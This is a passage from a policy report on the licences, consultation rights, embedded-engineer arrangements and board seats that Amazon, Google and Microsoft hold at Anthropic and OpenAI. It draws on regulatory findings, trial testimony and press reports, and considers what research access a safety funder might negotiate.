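The warnings to investors are somewhat better evidence. Lichtenberg reports that the cloud companies get "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms" through their marketplaces, and that Anthropic fears they may learn things about its operations that help them compete. A rival's right to open Claude's weights or read its training methods would be a far more serious risk. Anthropic could hardly leave it out while warning about pricing, and reporters reading the filing would probably notice it. Mowshowitz read the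 filing closely, and none of the ten main lessons he lists is about a partner licence. Amazon and Google are therefore unlikely to have a broad licence like Microsoft's at OpenAI, though a narrower right could more easily have gone unnoticed.

Investors can also have contractual rights to information, usually in an investors' rights agreement like the one among Anthropic's exhibits. The US National Venture Capital Association's template for these contracts, *Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025), covers information rights, a right of first offer on new shares, and registration rights, which help investors sell their shares to the public.

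The information investors receive under agreements of this kind is mostly financial. Large investors typically receive annual and quarterly accounts, and some can inspect the company's books and question its officers. The company can often withhold trade secrets. These rights often end when the company goes public, because it must then publish its accounts.

Anthropic may have agreed to different terms, but several of its largest investors are also its competitors, which is a reason to give them weaker rights than usual. If it followed the custom, these information rights ended in November 2026 and never covered trade secrets such as the weights. A safety funder that wanted research access would have to negotiate it as a separate term, and should make sure the term stays in force after a listing.

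### Claude on the partners' clouds

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude to their cloud customers, but a company can sell a model without holding its weights. A marketplace can bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. Microsoft did not need the weights when Claude first went on sale through its Foundry service in late 2025. According to Anthropic's documentation, the models then ran on Anthropic's own infrastructure, and Microsoft handled access and billing.

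Amazon runs Claude itself, through Bedrock. As Amazon's documentation has described the service, a developer delivers its model to Amazon, which copies the software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer has no access to these accounts, so it cannot see customers' prompts or the model's answers. Amazon therefore has a working copy of Claude, but any right to study that copy would have to come from the contract, as with Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI's models.

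On December 2, 2026, AWS and Anthropic announced that Claude could also run inside customers' own buildings. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), the customer provides the space and electricity, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Akbank, a Turkish bank, and Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company, are among the interested organisations. Since Claude processes requests on site, its weights must be there in some form, but the customer still reaches Claude through the same Bedrock interface as other customers. Amazon mentions research institutions as possible users, and one of them could have a frontier model on its premises and still have only black-box access.

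AWS has to meet Anthropic's security requirements for these sites. Anthropic will let its weights leave its own systems, at least when they are controlled by a company that can secure them to Anthropic's satisfaction. A small research institute would find meeting that standard much harder than Amazon does, and might do better to rent secured machines from a cloud company that Anthropic already trusts.

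AWS also promises "Zero Operator Access" while Claude is answering requests, meaning that its own staff cannot see inside the process. AWS offers this mainly to reassure customers about their data, but if it works, it should also stop staff from reading the weights and activations in memory during that time. The promise leaves open who can access the stored copy of the model and what engineers can see when they prepare Claude for a new chip. Less is known about how Google protects Claude on its cloud. Microsoft's arrangement may have changed since 2025, now that Anthropic has begun buying large amounts of Microsoft's computing capacity.

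### Early features and joint chip work

Amazon also received some privileges that other cloud companies did not. When it agreed in November 2024 to invest another $4 billion, Amazon and Anthropic announced that AWS customers would get early access, for a limited period, to fine-tuning new Claude models on their own data. The privilege went to Amazon's customers, so a researcher could have used it by opening an AWS account, without buying shares. Like OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it did not give users the model weights.

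The same announcement described joint work on Amazon's Trainium chip. Anthropic's engineers would write low-level code for the chip and work with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design unit, on future versions. Engineers who design a chip around a customer's needs probably learn something about the customer's models, such as their size or which calculations take the longest, but they do not necessarily see the weights. Since Anthropic's own staff write much of the code, Anthropic may be able to keep many details to itself, and it may learn more about Amazon's chips than Amazon learns about Claude.

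Amazon's newest privilege, from December 2026, is a service for building AI agents on Bedrock. It includes Anthropic's "agent harness", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. AWS operates the service, so Amazon now runs the harness as well as Anthropic's models. The harness could interest researchers who study how agents behave, but customers receive it as a finished product.

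### Comparison with Microsoft's licence at OpenAI

Amazon must have some kind of licence from Anthropic, because it could not otherwise run and sell Claude. Its known rights let it serve Claude to customers, whereas Microsoft's October 2025 agreement with OpenAI let Microsoft use OpenAI's weights, code and methods in its own products and, within limits, in its own attempt to build AGI.

Microsoft obtained its licence from OpenAI with $13 billion, while Google has put $33 billion into Anthropic without any known equivalent. Bargaining power seems to explain this difference better than the size of the investment. OpenAI had few other sources of computing power when it granted the first licence in 2019. Anthropic has had Amazon and Google as competing suppliers since 2023, and later added Microsoft, so none of them could easily demand its technology in exchange for chips. A safety funder with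 less money and no chips would have even less leverage.

The redactions leave some doubt about the account above, though probably not about its main point. American securities rules let a company redact terms that it keeps confidential and that are not material, meaning they would not matter to a reasonable investor. Anthropic redacted chip prices, funding targets and several conversion prices on this basis. It could hardly argue that a rival's right to copy or study Claude was immaterial, so the redactions are unlikely to conceal a broad licence.

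The contracts that Anthropic did not file are a larger gap. They presumably set out who at Amazon, Google and Microsoft can handle Claude's weights, and for what purposes. They may also cover unreleased models. Amazon has often put a new Claude model on sale the same day that Anthropic released it, and must have needed time to install and test it first. Some of Amazon's engineers therefore probably get each new model before the public does, which an outside safety evaluator would also want. It is not public whether they may use it for anything besides preparing it for sale.

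## What competition authorities found when they could demand documents

Competition authorities have read contracts that OpenAI, Anthropic and their partners never published. Between late 2023 and early 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Britain's CMA used legal powers to obtain agreements and internal documents from the companies. FTC staff found that developers had shared models, training methods and other technical knowledge with their cloud partners, but the published findings rarely name the companies. The CMA named the companies but removed many details from what it published. It mainly examined how far Microsoft, Amazon and Google could steer the developers' businesses.

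### The FTC's study of three partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC sent compulsory orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, and Anthropic about the three partnerships between them. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand such information without a specific enforcement purpose. The companies had to hand over their agreements, including side letters, and explain the reasons for each deal. They also had to describe regular meetings, any influence over the partner's decisions, and any expectation of privileged access to the partner's products or services. The companies supplied information through September 2024, and FTC staff published a report in January 2025.

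The law protects trade secrets, so staff combined or anonymised much of what they found. They often wrote "at least one partnership" or "multiple partnerships" and blacked out names. Two findings about "at least one" partnership may concern different companies, so a reader cannot combine them to reconstruct any single contract.

### Access to models, methods and engineers

FTC staff describe AI models, training methods and related source code as developers' valuable property. They found that multiple partnerships gave the cloud company access to some of this technology, and in some cases the right to test or commercialise it. One of the three partnerships involves OpenAI and the other two involve Anthropic, so "multiple" must include at least one of Anthropic's. This is the best public hint that Amazon or Google had rights beyond those in Anthropic's filings.

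This is only weak evidence, because a contract to run and sell Claude might have been enough to count as access to a core technology. "Test" could also mean checking that a model works on the cloud company's chips, which is very different from the experiments a safety researcher would want to run.

Staff also found documents indicating that the partnerships would give cloud companies direct access to the specifications of cutting-edge models, and to the methods for developing, testing and deploying them. Access to specifications may be less valuable than it sounds, because the example staff cite is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. Development methods are much harder for an outsider to get, and more useful to a researcher trying to explain a model's behaviour.

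One document comes close to describing a research right. Early in one partnership, the cloud company listed "potential collaborations". They included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning lessons about the first and largest stage of training, and making the partner's models available for research. Staff blacked out the word before "research", so it is unclear whose research or what kind. Staff also did not record whether the idea became a contract term.

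The cloud companies had commercial reasons for wanting this knowledge. One company saw its partnership as a "bridge" for learning about frontier models until its own were competitive. A separate document describes partnering as a quicker way to learn the "art" of refining such models. One of the five companies raised the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. Developers therefore had reason to limit what they shared, but at least some shared a good deal.

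Employees probably carried much of this information between companies. At least one partnership provided for the two companies to exchange employees, who could join the other company's teams, develop products there and spend most of their time there. One company described these embedded employees as "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. Another document records interest in having senior engineers and data scientists work with the partner on training and fine-tuning models, running them faster and researching new architectures. That work would be hard to do without access to the models' internals.

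This fits Casper and colleagues' observation that only the developer's staff know some of what a researcher needs. A safety funder might get more from placing two or three researchers inside a developer than from a right to receive documents. But an embedded engineer normally works on something the host wants done, so a researcher looking for faults in the host's models would need a contract that specifies which questions they may pursue and what they may publish.

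At least one cloud company also had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Any customer can collect outputs through an API, but developers usually forbid customers to train competing models on them, so the permission to train on the outputs was probably as much of a privilege as the outputs themselves. A second cloud company was interested in getting its partner's data directly, though staff did not report that it succeeded.

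### Consultation, advance notice and early releases

FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives consult with or advise the developer. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions, and one gave it input on a subject that staff redacted. The companies varied in how far they used these rights, and staff cautioned that the rights varied in how much they could affect a developer's daily operations.

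At least one partnership also effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud as current as those on its own API, so it could not release a new model on its own first. A similar term may explain Amazon's same-day launches of new Claude models, although staff did not name the partnership.

Advance notice of a release is probably one of the easier things for a developer to offer a safety funder. It would help outside evaluators have staff and computing power ready when the model arrived. But notice does not include permission to test the model, which an evaluator would have to negotiate separately.

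At least one developer was also contractually required to give its partner financial and performance information. One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends, and one described its partnership as a multi-year "crystal ball" for predicting what infrastructure AI would need. Such figures could help a funder forecast AI progress but would not help it find out whether a model was safe.

### What the two commissioners disputed

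Two FTC commissioners voted to publish the report but dissented from its fifth section, where staff discuss the partnerships' possible effects on competition. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a study of three partnerships, completed within a year, could not support broad conclusions about the industry. He advised readers to skip that section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Staff had themselves written that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond the report's scope.

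Holyoak (2025) shared these concerns in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*. She also wanted future work to examine whether agreements between AI companies could restrict free speech in consumer products.

The dispute barely weakens the evidence on access. Most of that evidence is in the fourth section, and neither commissioner pointed to a factual error in the report, although Holyoak did not agree with all of it. Ferguson thought the report added "valuable insights gleaned from company documents". The remarks about "cloning" and the "art" of refining models come from the disputed section, but they are quotations from the companies, and the commissioners were objecting to staff speculation about what might follow.

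### Why the CMA found influence but not control

British merger law recognises three levels of control over a company. A controlling interest is outright legal control, usually through a majority of the votes. An investor has de facto control if it can determine the company's policy, meaning its strategy and its behaviour in the market, without a controlling interest. It has material influence if it can affect that policy but not determine it. The CMA can review a deal that takes an investor from one level to a higher one.

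Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. This concession carried little risk, because it was too late for the CMA to review the 2019 deal. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had even that much influence, but by September 2024 it was telling the CMA that Microsoft had some kind of hold over five "critical inputs". The CMA redacted the description of that hold. Both companies had an interest in how the CMA saw their relationship, so the CMA's reading of their internal documents is better evidence than their statements to it.

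The CMA opened its investigation because of the events of November 2023. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and told Microsoft less than an hour before announcing it publicly. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and the company reinstated Altman within days.

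The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of these events. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but his executives and staff also put heavy pressure on the board. Microsoft's views on the new directors reached the board only through Altman and were not decisive. Microsoft's large investment had not given it a say in the dismissal. Its ability to employ OpenAI's whole workforce helped it afterwards, but few foundations could match that.

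The CMA then weighed three possible sources of control: investment and governance, computing power, and intellectual property.

Microsoft had few formal governance rights at OpenAI, but the CMA found that the two companies' senior managers were in regular contact, and that Microsoft had at times used its position as the largest funder to exert "considerable influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy. By early 2025 this influence had weakened somewhat. OpenAI had raised money from others, including more than $1 billion from the investment firm Thrive Capital, and its nonprofit's board had grown from four members to ten.

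Computing power gave Microsoft a stronger hold on OpenAI. Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier for years, while OpenAI's needs grew quickly. The CMA found that this control of supply let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI. One practice, which the CMA redacted, had made it harder for OpenAI to sell its products and to work with certain companies that used other clouds. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up some of its exclusivity and took a right of first refusal on new capacity, though it remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API. The CMA thought Microsoft could still use computing power to exert a high degree of influence over OpenAI.

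The CMA's section on intellectual property is the most heavily redacted. It considers whether Microsoft's licence and consent rights limited what OpenAI could do with its own models, and does not discuss what Microsoft's engineers could do with them. The companies' internal documents apparently contradicted the account of the consent rights that both had initially given. The CMA redacted that account and the examples from the documents, but it introduces the examples with "However" and says there were numerous instances.

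Three examples are only partly redacted. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company seems to have built its product through OpenAI's ordinary API. Around the same time Apple proposed putting ChatGPT features in its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content to let OpenAI make that deal. In late 2024 OpenAI decided not to pursue something, but the CMA redacted what it was.

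The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not control its policy. OpenAI had found new investors and other sources of computing power, and had launched a version of ChatGPT aimed at Microsoft's own business customers. It also decided for itself which models to develop and what research to pursue. The CMA therefore could not review the partnership, but stressed that this did not clear it of competition concerns.

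The published decision offers little encouragement to a safety funder hoping to redirect OpenAI's research. Microsoft's influence came mostly from supplying what OpenAI could not easily get elsewhere and from its say over certain commercial deals. Nothing in the decision indicates that Microsoft chose OpenAI's research projects.

### Amazon's and Google's rights at Anthropic

The CMA had already looked at Anthropic's two main partnerships in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). The table compares the rights the CMA described across its three decisions, several of which have since changed.

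| | Microsoft at OpenAI, March 2025 | Amazon at Anthropic, September 2024 | Google at Anthropic, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and board seats | Investor protections only; no seat | Notes convertible into non-voting shares | Non-voting shares and notes; no seat |
| Consultation | Regular contact between senior managers | Right to consult, advise and raise concerns | Right to consult, advise and raise concerns |
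| Computing power | Main supplier, with a right of first refusal on new capacity | Primary supplier, not exclusive | Supplier, not exclusive |
| Rights to models | Exclusive licence to intellectual property, with exceptions | Non-exclusive licence for use in Amazon's services; sale through Bedrock | Non-exclusive right to sell through Google's cloud |
| CMA's finding | High material influence, no control | Undecided | No material influence |

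Amazon and Google could each consult with and advise Anthropic's management on "significant business issues". The CMA redacted the examples of such issues and some further rights. Google's rights were in a side letter, a separate agreement that adds terms for one investor. Google first signed it in October 2022, but the CMA did not learn its contents until April 2024, while investigating Amazon. A merger authority went 18 months without knowing about these terms, so the public could easily miss a research right in a similar letter.

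The consultation rights do not seem to have given Google much power. Other investors in Anthropic held the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. The CMA found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google when it set its commercial policy. The companies had a lot of contact, but it was mostly technical and concerned the contracts for computing power and distribution. Those contracts did not require Anthropic to get Google's consent for anything. Anthropic also appeared to have arranged its suppliers so that it did not depend on any one of them.

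A safety funder could plausibly negotiate the same consultation right, since several investors had it. The right would let the funder meet with management to argue for better testing or ask for access, but Anthropic could refuse either request.

Amazon denied having material influence over Anthropic, and the CMA never decided whether it did. The CMA could review the deal only if Anthropic's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK, and neither was true. The outcome is therefore not evidence for or against such influence, though reports that the deal was "cleared" might suggest that the CMA had found Amazon's rights to be weak.

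Amazon's licence let it use Anthropic's models in its own services. Amazon said its developers would reach the models through Bedrock, as its cloud customers do. By that account, most of Amazon's engineers had ordinary customer access to Claude. The CMA did not list an equivalent licence for Google.

This seems to conflict with the FTC's finding that at least one of Anthropic's partners had access to some core technology. The simplest explanation is that FTC staff counted the copy of Claude that a cloud company needs to host it as core technology. The redacted clauses might instead grant broader access, which the CMA had no particular reason to describe because it was looking for influence over Anthropic's business.

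Amazon and Google may have accepted non-voting shares and no board seat partly because they feared merger law. A May 2024 submission to the CMA, published by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 (2024), argued that large technology companies had "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny". It was meant to persuade the CMA to investigate, so it is hardly neutral, but the argument is plausible. If merger law did deter Amazon and Google, a funder with no AI business might have been able to ask for more governance rights than they did, although Anthropic's founders also wanted to keep control.

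### Microsoft's observer seat

Microsoft briefly had an observer on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. It obtained the right to appoint one in December 2023, after the crisis over Altman. According to Fast Company Middle East, the observer could attend meetings and see confidential information but could not vote. Gizmodo identifies the observer as Dee Templeton, a Microsoft executive.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024. It wrote in a letter, quoted in Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024), that it had seen "significant progress" from the new board and no longer considered the role necessary. Alex Haffner, a competition lawyer interviewed in Chan's *Microsoft resigns from OpenAI board as antitrust scrutiny intensifies* (2024), thought scrutiny from regulators had heavily influenced the decision. Authorities in the European Union, Britain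 and the United States were examining the partnership at the time.

Haffner is probably right. Leaving the board helped Microsoft's case, since the CMA later listed the loss of the seat among the signs that Microsoft's influence was limited. Bass (2024) reported that Apple, which had been about to take an observer role, dropped the plan at the same time. If Microsoft had left only because it was satisfied with the board, that would not explain why Apple stayed out.

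OpenAI decided to have no observers. Instead, it promised to meet regularly with its main partners, including Microsoft and Apple, and with investment firms that had backed it, including Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures. The meetings were meant to keep them informed of its progress and to help them work together on safety and security. Microsoft kept its licence and its other contacts with OpenAI, so it probably lost little technical knowledge when it lost the observer seat.

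American law has since become a clearer obstacle to such seats. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies, with exceptions for small overlaps. In January 2025 the FTC and the Department of Justice filed a legal argument in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Board Observers Are Subject to the Antitrust Laws' Prohibition on Interlocking Directorates* (2025), a memo by the law firm Cadwalader, quotes their view that nobody can avoid the ban "by serving as an 'observer' on a competitor's board". The agencies also argued that a company cannot avoid it by sending someone else to observe.

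This was the agencies' interpretation of the law, and they took no position on whether Musk should win, according to Reuters' *US supports Musk argument in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025). Commissioners from both parties supported the filing. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined, backed it except for an argument about a different statute. The filing came six months after Microsoft left the board, so it cannot have prompted that decision. But Cadwalader notes that two FTC commissioners had objected to board observers at competing companies as early as 2020, and Microsoft's lawyers probably knew this.

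A foundation that builds no AI does not compete with OpenAI or Anthropic, so Section 8 should not prevent it from having a director or observer at one of them. Seats at both could be a problem because the two developers compete with each other, and the same person could not sit on both boards. Under the agencies' reasoning, sending a different employee to each might not solve this. A funder that backs several developers would have to choose one board or find another way to stay informed.

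An observer seat, like the Alder charity's right to appoint a director, would bring no research access, though the observer might hear about release plans or a dispute over safety testing. Microsoft's seat also lasted only about seven months, although Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. A research programme of several years would need something more durable.

### Questions the authorities did not ask

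The authorities were investigating competition, which shaped the evidence they collected. In its orders, the FTC asked about privileged access to products and services, but not whether a partner's researchers could examine a model's activations, remove its safeguards or publish what they found. The absence of a safety research right from the findings is therefore weak evidence that no partner had one. Staff also grouped models, methods and source code together, so it is unclear which of the access levels described in the first section each cloud company had.

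The FTC's evidence ends in September 2024, and the CMA decided the Microsoft case in March 2025. Since then, Microsoft and OpenAI have rewritten their agreement twice, and Anthropic has signed new funding and cloud contracts with its partners, so any particular right the authorities found may have expired or expanded. The finding about embedded engineers has probably held up better, because companies that build chips and products together need their engineers to talk to each other, whatever the current contract allows.

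## How partners have used their access, from testimony, reporting and published research

Court testimony in 2026 revealed some details that the competition authorities had left out of their reports. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders and early donors, had sued the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission and accused Microsoft of helping. Microsoft's executives had to explain under oath why they had wanted OpenAI's technology and what they got. Their testimony and several years of press reports suggest that Microsoft used its licence mainly to build products, and that owning the rights did not guarantee its staff the documents, explanations or early versions they wanted.

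### Testimony about the licence

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified on May 11, 2026 that access to OpenAI's technology was central to Microsoft's willingness to invest, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Besides the licence, Microsoft received OpenAI's "know-how" and the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI. In future, it is entitled to place one for every ten people OpenAI employs.

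FTC staff described employee exchanges between companies they didn't name, probably including Microsoft and OpenAI. It is unclear how many of the hundreds of places for its employees Microsoft has filled. Still, a developer that agreed to host that many of a competitor's employees could host three safety researchers if it wanted to.

Nadella also said Microsoft needed to learn from OpenAI because it could not build two supercomputers, one for its own researchers and one for OpenAI, and so was "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development", as GeekWire quotes him. He wanted Microsoft to keep building its own knowledge at the same time. In an April 2022 email he had worried that Microsoft would become IBM and OpenAI the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft's software for its early personal computers.

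Microsoft had worried about this from the start. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve the first $1 billion. Scott wrote that "gaps in experience and talent" would make it slow and risky for Microsoft to build its own programme, according to GeekWire's report on his testimony. He also wanted a customer whose demands would teach Microsoft what kind of data centres to build. Within six months the two companies had built the supercomputer that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Microsoft's engineers learned about OpenAI's technology partly because OpenAI needed their help to run it, and a safety funder would have no such help to offer.

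Nadella maintained that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to intellectual property and not control of OpenAI, according to Redmond Magazine (2026). However, the more than 200 court documents that GeekWire reviewed before the trial include an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 about Microsoft's right to approve "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a change of structure. These decisions needed the consent of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it could block them on its own.

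OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure in 2025 because of this right. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's deals, testified that Microsoft had never rejected a request. Under the same rule, a funder that had contributed 1 percent of the money could not have blocked anything alone.

Microsoft also had informal influence. While Altman was negotiating his return in November 2023, he asked Nadella about possible directors. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, formerly of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, formerly on Amazon's board, because of their ties to competitors, and neither joined. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later became a director. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored him, which fits the CMA's view that his opinions were not decisive.

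GeekWire points out that the exhibits released before the trial were a partial record, chosen to support Musk's case. Musk's lawyers wanted Microsoft to look powerful, while Microsoft wanted to look like a company that had taken a risk on a young supplier. Microsoft's right to place employees at OpenAI is among the more reliable details in the trial evidence, because Microsoft had no reason to exaggerate something that hurt its case.

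The verdict does not help decide between the two accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims on May 18 because he had sued too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jury never had to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach of OpenAI's charitable trust.

### What Microsoft built with the technology

Nadella made his broadest claim about Microsoft's rights in an interview during the crisis over Altman's dismissal. He said that if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow, Microsoft could continue the work by itself. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," he said, according to Windows Central. When the interview came up at Musk's trial, Nadella said he had been trying to show customers "that they can count on us", The American Bazaar reported.

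Microsoft's actions that weekend suggest that the rights alone were not enough. It set up a new subsidiary to employ OpenAI's staff and estimated that absorbing them would cost roughly $25 billion, nearly twice what it had agreed to invest in OpenAI. Nadella said in his deposition that this was partly to stop them from joining competitors. But Microsoft would hardly have considered spending so much if its own engineers could easily have continued the work from OpenAI's files.

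Nadella was more specific in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel. OpenAI was designing its own AI chips, and Dylan Patel asked how much of that programme Microsoft could see. "All of it," Nadella replied, and he agreed that the only exception was consumer hardware. Microsoft planned to build OpenAI's designs for OpenAI first and then extend them for its own use. Microsoft had also given OpenAI some of its own intellectual property when the two were building supercomputers together.

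Nadella also said Microsoft would use OpenAI's models "to the maximum" across its products, and would train some of the models further on data that only Microsoft had. He mentioned reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and mid-training, a stage between the first large training run and the final refinements. Both change a model's weights. Mid-training in particular goes well beyond what a customer could do with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so his remarks are the clearest public sign that Microsoft can alter OpenAI's models. But he was describing plans, and did not say whether Microsoft's engineers would handle the files themselves.

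Microsoft has used the licence mostly for its products, including the Bing chatbot and the Copilot assistants in its office software. Wetter testified that the partnership had brought in about $9.5 billion of direct revenue through March 2025. He put Microsoft's total spending on OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, at more than $100 billion by June 2026. With that much to recover, Microsoft has a strong reason to give product teams access before researchers.

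Microsoft has been slower to turn the access into competitive models of its own. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that its latest text model ranked 36th on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. He noted that Microsoft in theory had the right to copy OpenAI's code or train on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Nadella answered that the model was small, had entered the ranking at about 13th, and had used only around 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. He said he did not want to use computing power to duplicate what OpenAI already provided.

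Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, report that the deal with OpenAI had limited what Microsoft's AI unit could do. Microsoft released the text model shortly before the October 2025 agreement loosened those limits, so the model's low ranking is weak evidence of how useful OpenAI's code and methods were. Microsoft has since built a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, which learned from its own chains of thought instead of imitating those of other models. If that is accurate, Microsoft did not take the simplest route, which was to train the model on OpenAI's reasoning.

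### Disputes over documents and timing

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI unit. By June he was studying the secret algorithms behind models such as GPT-4, according to unnamed sources in Semafor's *Microsoft’s star AI chief peers into OpenAI’s code, highlighting an unusual rivalry* (2024). Some people at OpenAI resented having a competitor look at their work.

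People at Microsoft and OpenAI told Semafor that Microsoft's rights covered products OpenAI had launched, not its early research. But Microsoft often saw products long before the public did, because its engineers had to prepare them to run for millions of users. A funder that copied only the wording of Microsoft's licence might not get this early access, because it came from the work the companies did together.

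The arrangement worked less well for o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering. On a video call in the autumn of 2024, Suleyman wanted OpenAI's staff to explain how o1 worked and was annoyed that they had not given Microsoft documentation of its chain of thought. The Information's *Microsoft’s AI Guru Wants Independence From OpenAI* attributes this to one person on the call and two Microsoft employees who heard about it.

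The New York Times had already described what may have been the same call. In the passage that Thurrott's *New Report Details Growing Pains of Microsoft’s Partnership With OpenAI* quotes, OpenAI staff complained that Suleyman had yelled at an employee because he thought the company was delivering technology too slowly. The Information's sources and the Times's seem to have been on opposite sides of the argument, and each side had a reason to make the other look bad. But both said Suleyman complained that OpenAI was withholding or delaying something, so that part is probably true.

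Neither article establishes that OpenAI broke the contract. The redacted list of required disclosures in the 2023 contract may not have included an explanation of o1. The rights to research IP in the October 2025 agreement seem to cover how OpenAI taught o1 to reason. Microsoft may have asked for clearer wording because of disputes like this one, but neither company has given that as the reason.

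OpenAI also had complaints. The Times reported that Microsoft engineers had downloaded important OpenAI software without following the agreed procedures. The Times did not specify whether the software included model weights. Its account suggests that some Microsoft engineers had direct access to OpenAI's files, and that OpenAI relied partly on those engineers to follow the rules. A developer that has had this trouble with a partner of Microsoft's size would probably put tighter controls on an outside research group.

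An unnamed source quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* said OpenAI could comply with the contract while limiting its value to Microsoft. According to the source, OpenAI did not have to share a product until it was finished, and it could decide what counted as finished. By sharing it as late as possible, OpenAI could let Microsoft announce the product on the same day but make it hard for Microsoft to build a competing version. The source also said that Microsoft kept asking OpenAI's staff to explain the technology and often did not know what to ask.

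This is one anonymous person's account, repeated by a news site, and the complaint about Microsoft's questions reflects OpenAI's frustrations. The loophole is still believable because it follows from a licence that covers only finished products. It would hurt a safety funder more than it hurt Microsoft, which can still sell a model that arrives on launch day. A safety team that receives the model then cannot look for problems before the public uses it.

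A research agreement could address most of these problems in its wording. It could tie access to a date that the developer cannot easily move, such as the end of the main training run, list the documents due with each model, and set aside a number of hours for the developer's engineers to answer questions. Those hours may be the hardest for the developer to provide, since the same engineers are building the next model, and the agreement could not make reluctant engineers helpful.

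### The failed purchase of Windsurf

Microsoft's rights also interfered with OpenAI's other business. In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to pay $3 billion for Windsurf, a start-up that makes software for programming with AI. Axios' *Microsoft and OpenAI play high-stakes tug-of-war* (2025) reports that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to all of OpenAI's technology, including anything it gained by buying another company. "All" is probably too strong, given the exceptions the CMA described, but the agreement apparently covered Windsurf's technology. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, did not want Microsoft to have it, because Microsoft sells a competing product, GitHub Copilot.

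Accounts differ on whether Microsoft was willing to make an exception. Windows Central reported during the talks that Microsoft would leave Windsurf's technology out of its new agreement with OpenAI. After OpenAI's Windsurf deal collapsed, Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal* reported that Microsoft had refused. Both reports could be right, because Microsoft may have offered the exception as part of the new agreement, which was still months away, but refused to grant it separately.

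Thurrott also reports that Microsoft made an exception for io, designer Jony Ive's hardware start-up, because Microsoft had no plans to make AI devices for consumers. That fits the October 2025 licence, which excludes consumer hardware.

OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf had fallen through by July 11. Mohan and several colleagues went to Google, which also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Windsurf's technology in a deal worth $2.4 billion. *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding* attributes the failure of OpenAI's purchase partly to Microsoft's right to the technology.

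A safety funder does not sell programming tools, so a start-up would have less reason to fear it. But OpenAI has now lost an acquisition over a broad access right, and its lawyers would probably resist another clause covering everything the company owns or later buys. OpenAI would find it easier to grant a right to study named models for research only.

### Amazon and the end of Microsoft's exclusivity

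In the November 2025 interview, Nadella interpreted Microsoft's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API very broadly. Dylan Patel asked what would happen if OpenAI and another company, such as Salesforce, trained a model together and wanted to run it on Amazon's cloud. Nadella said they would have to use Azure, with only a few exceptions, such as the US government.

OpenAI's February 2026 deal with Amazon was hard to reconcile with that reading. The April amendment removed the conflict because Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models, as Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reported.

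Microsoft gave up the right in exchange for concessions, less than six months after Nadella had described it as firm. This shows that even the largest partner's rights can change when the developer finds other suppliers. A funder should expect the developer to ask it for changes too, and decide in advance which parts of its access it would refuse to give up.

### The Deployment Safety Board

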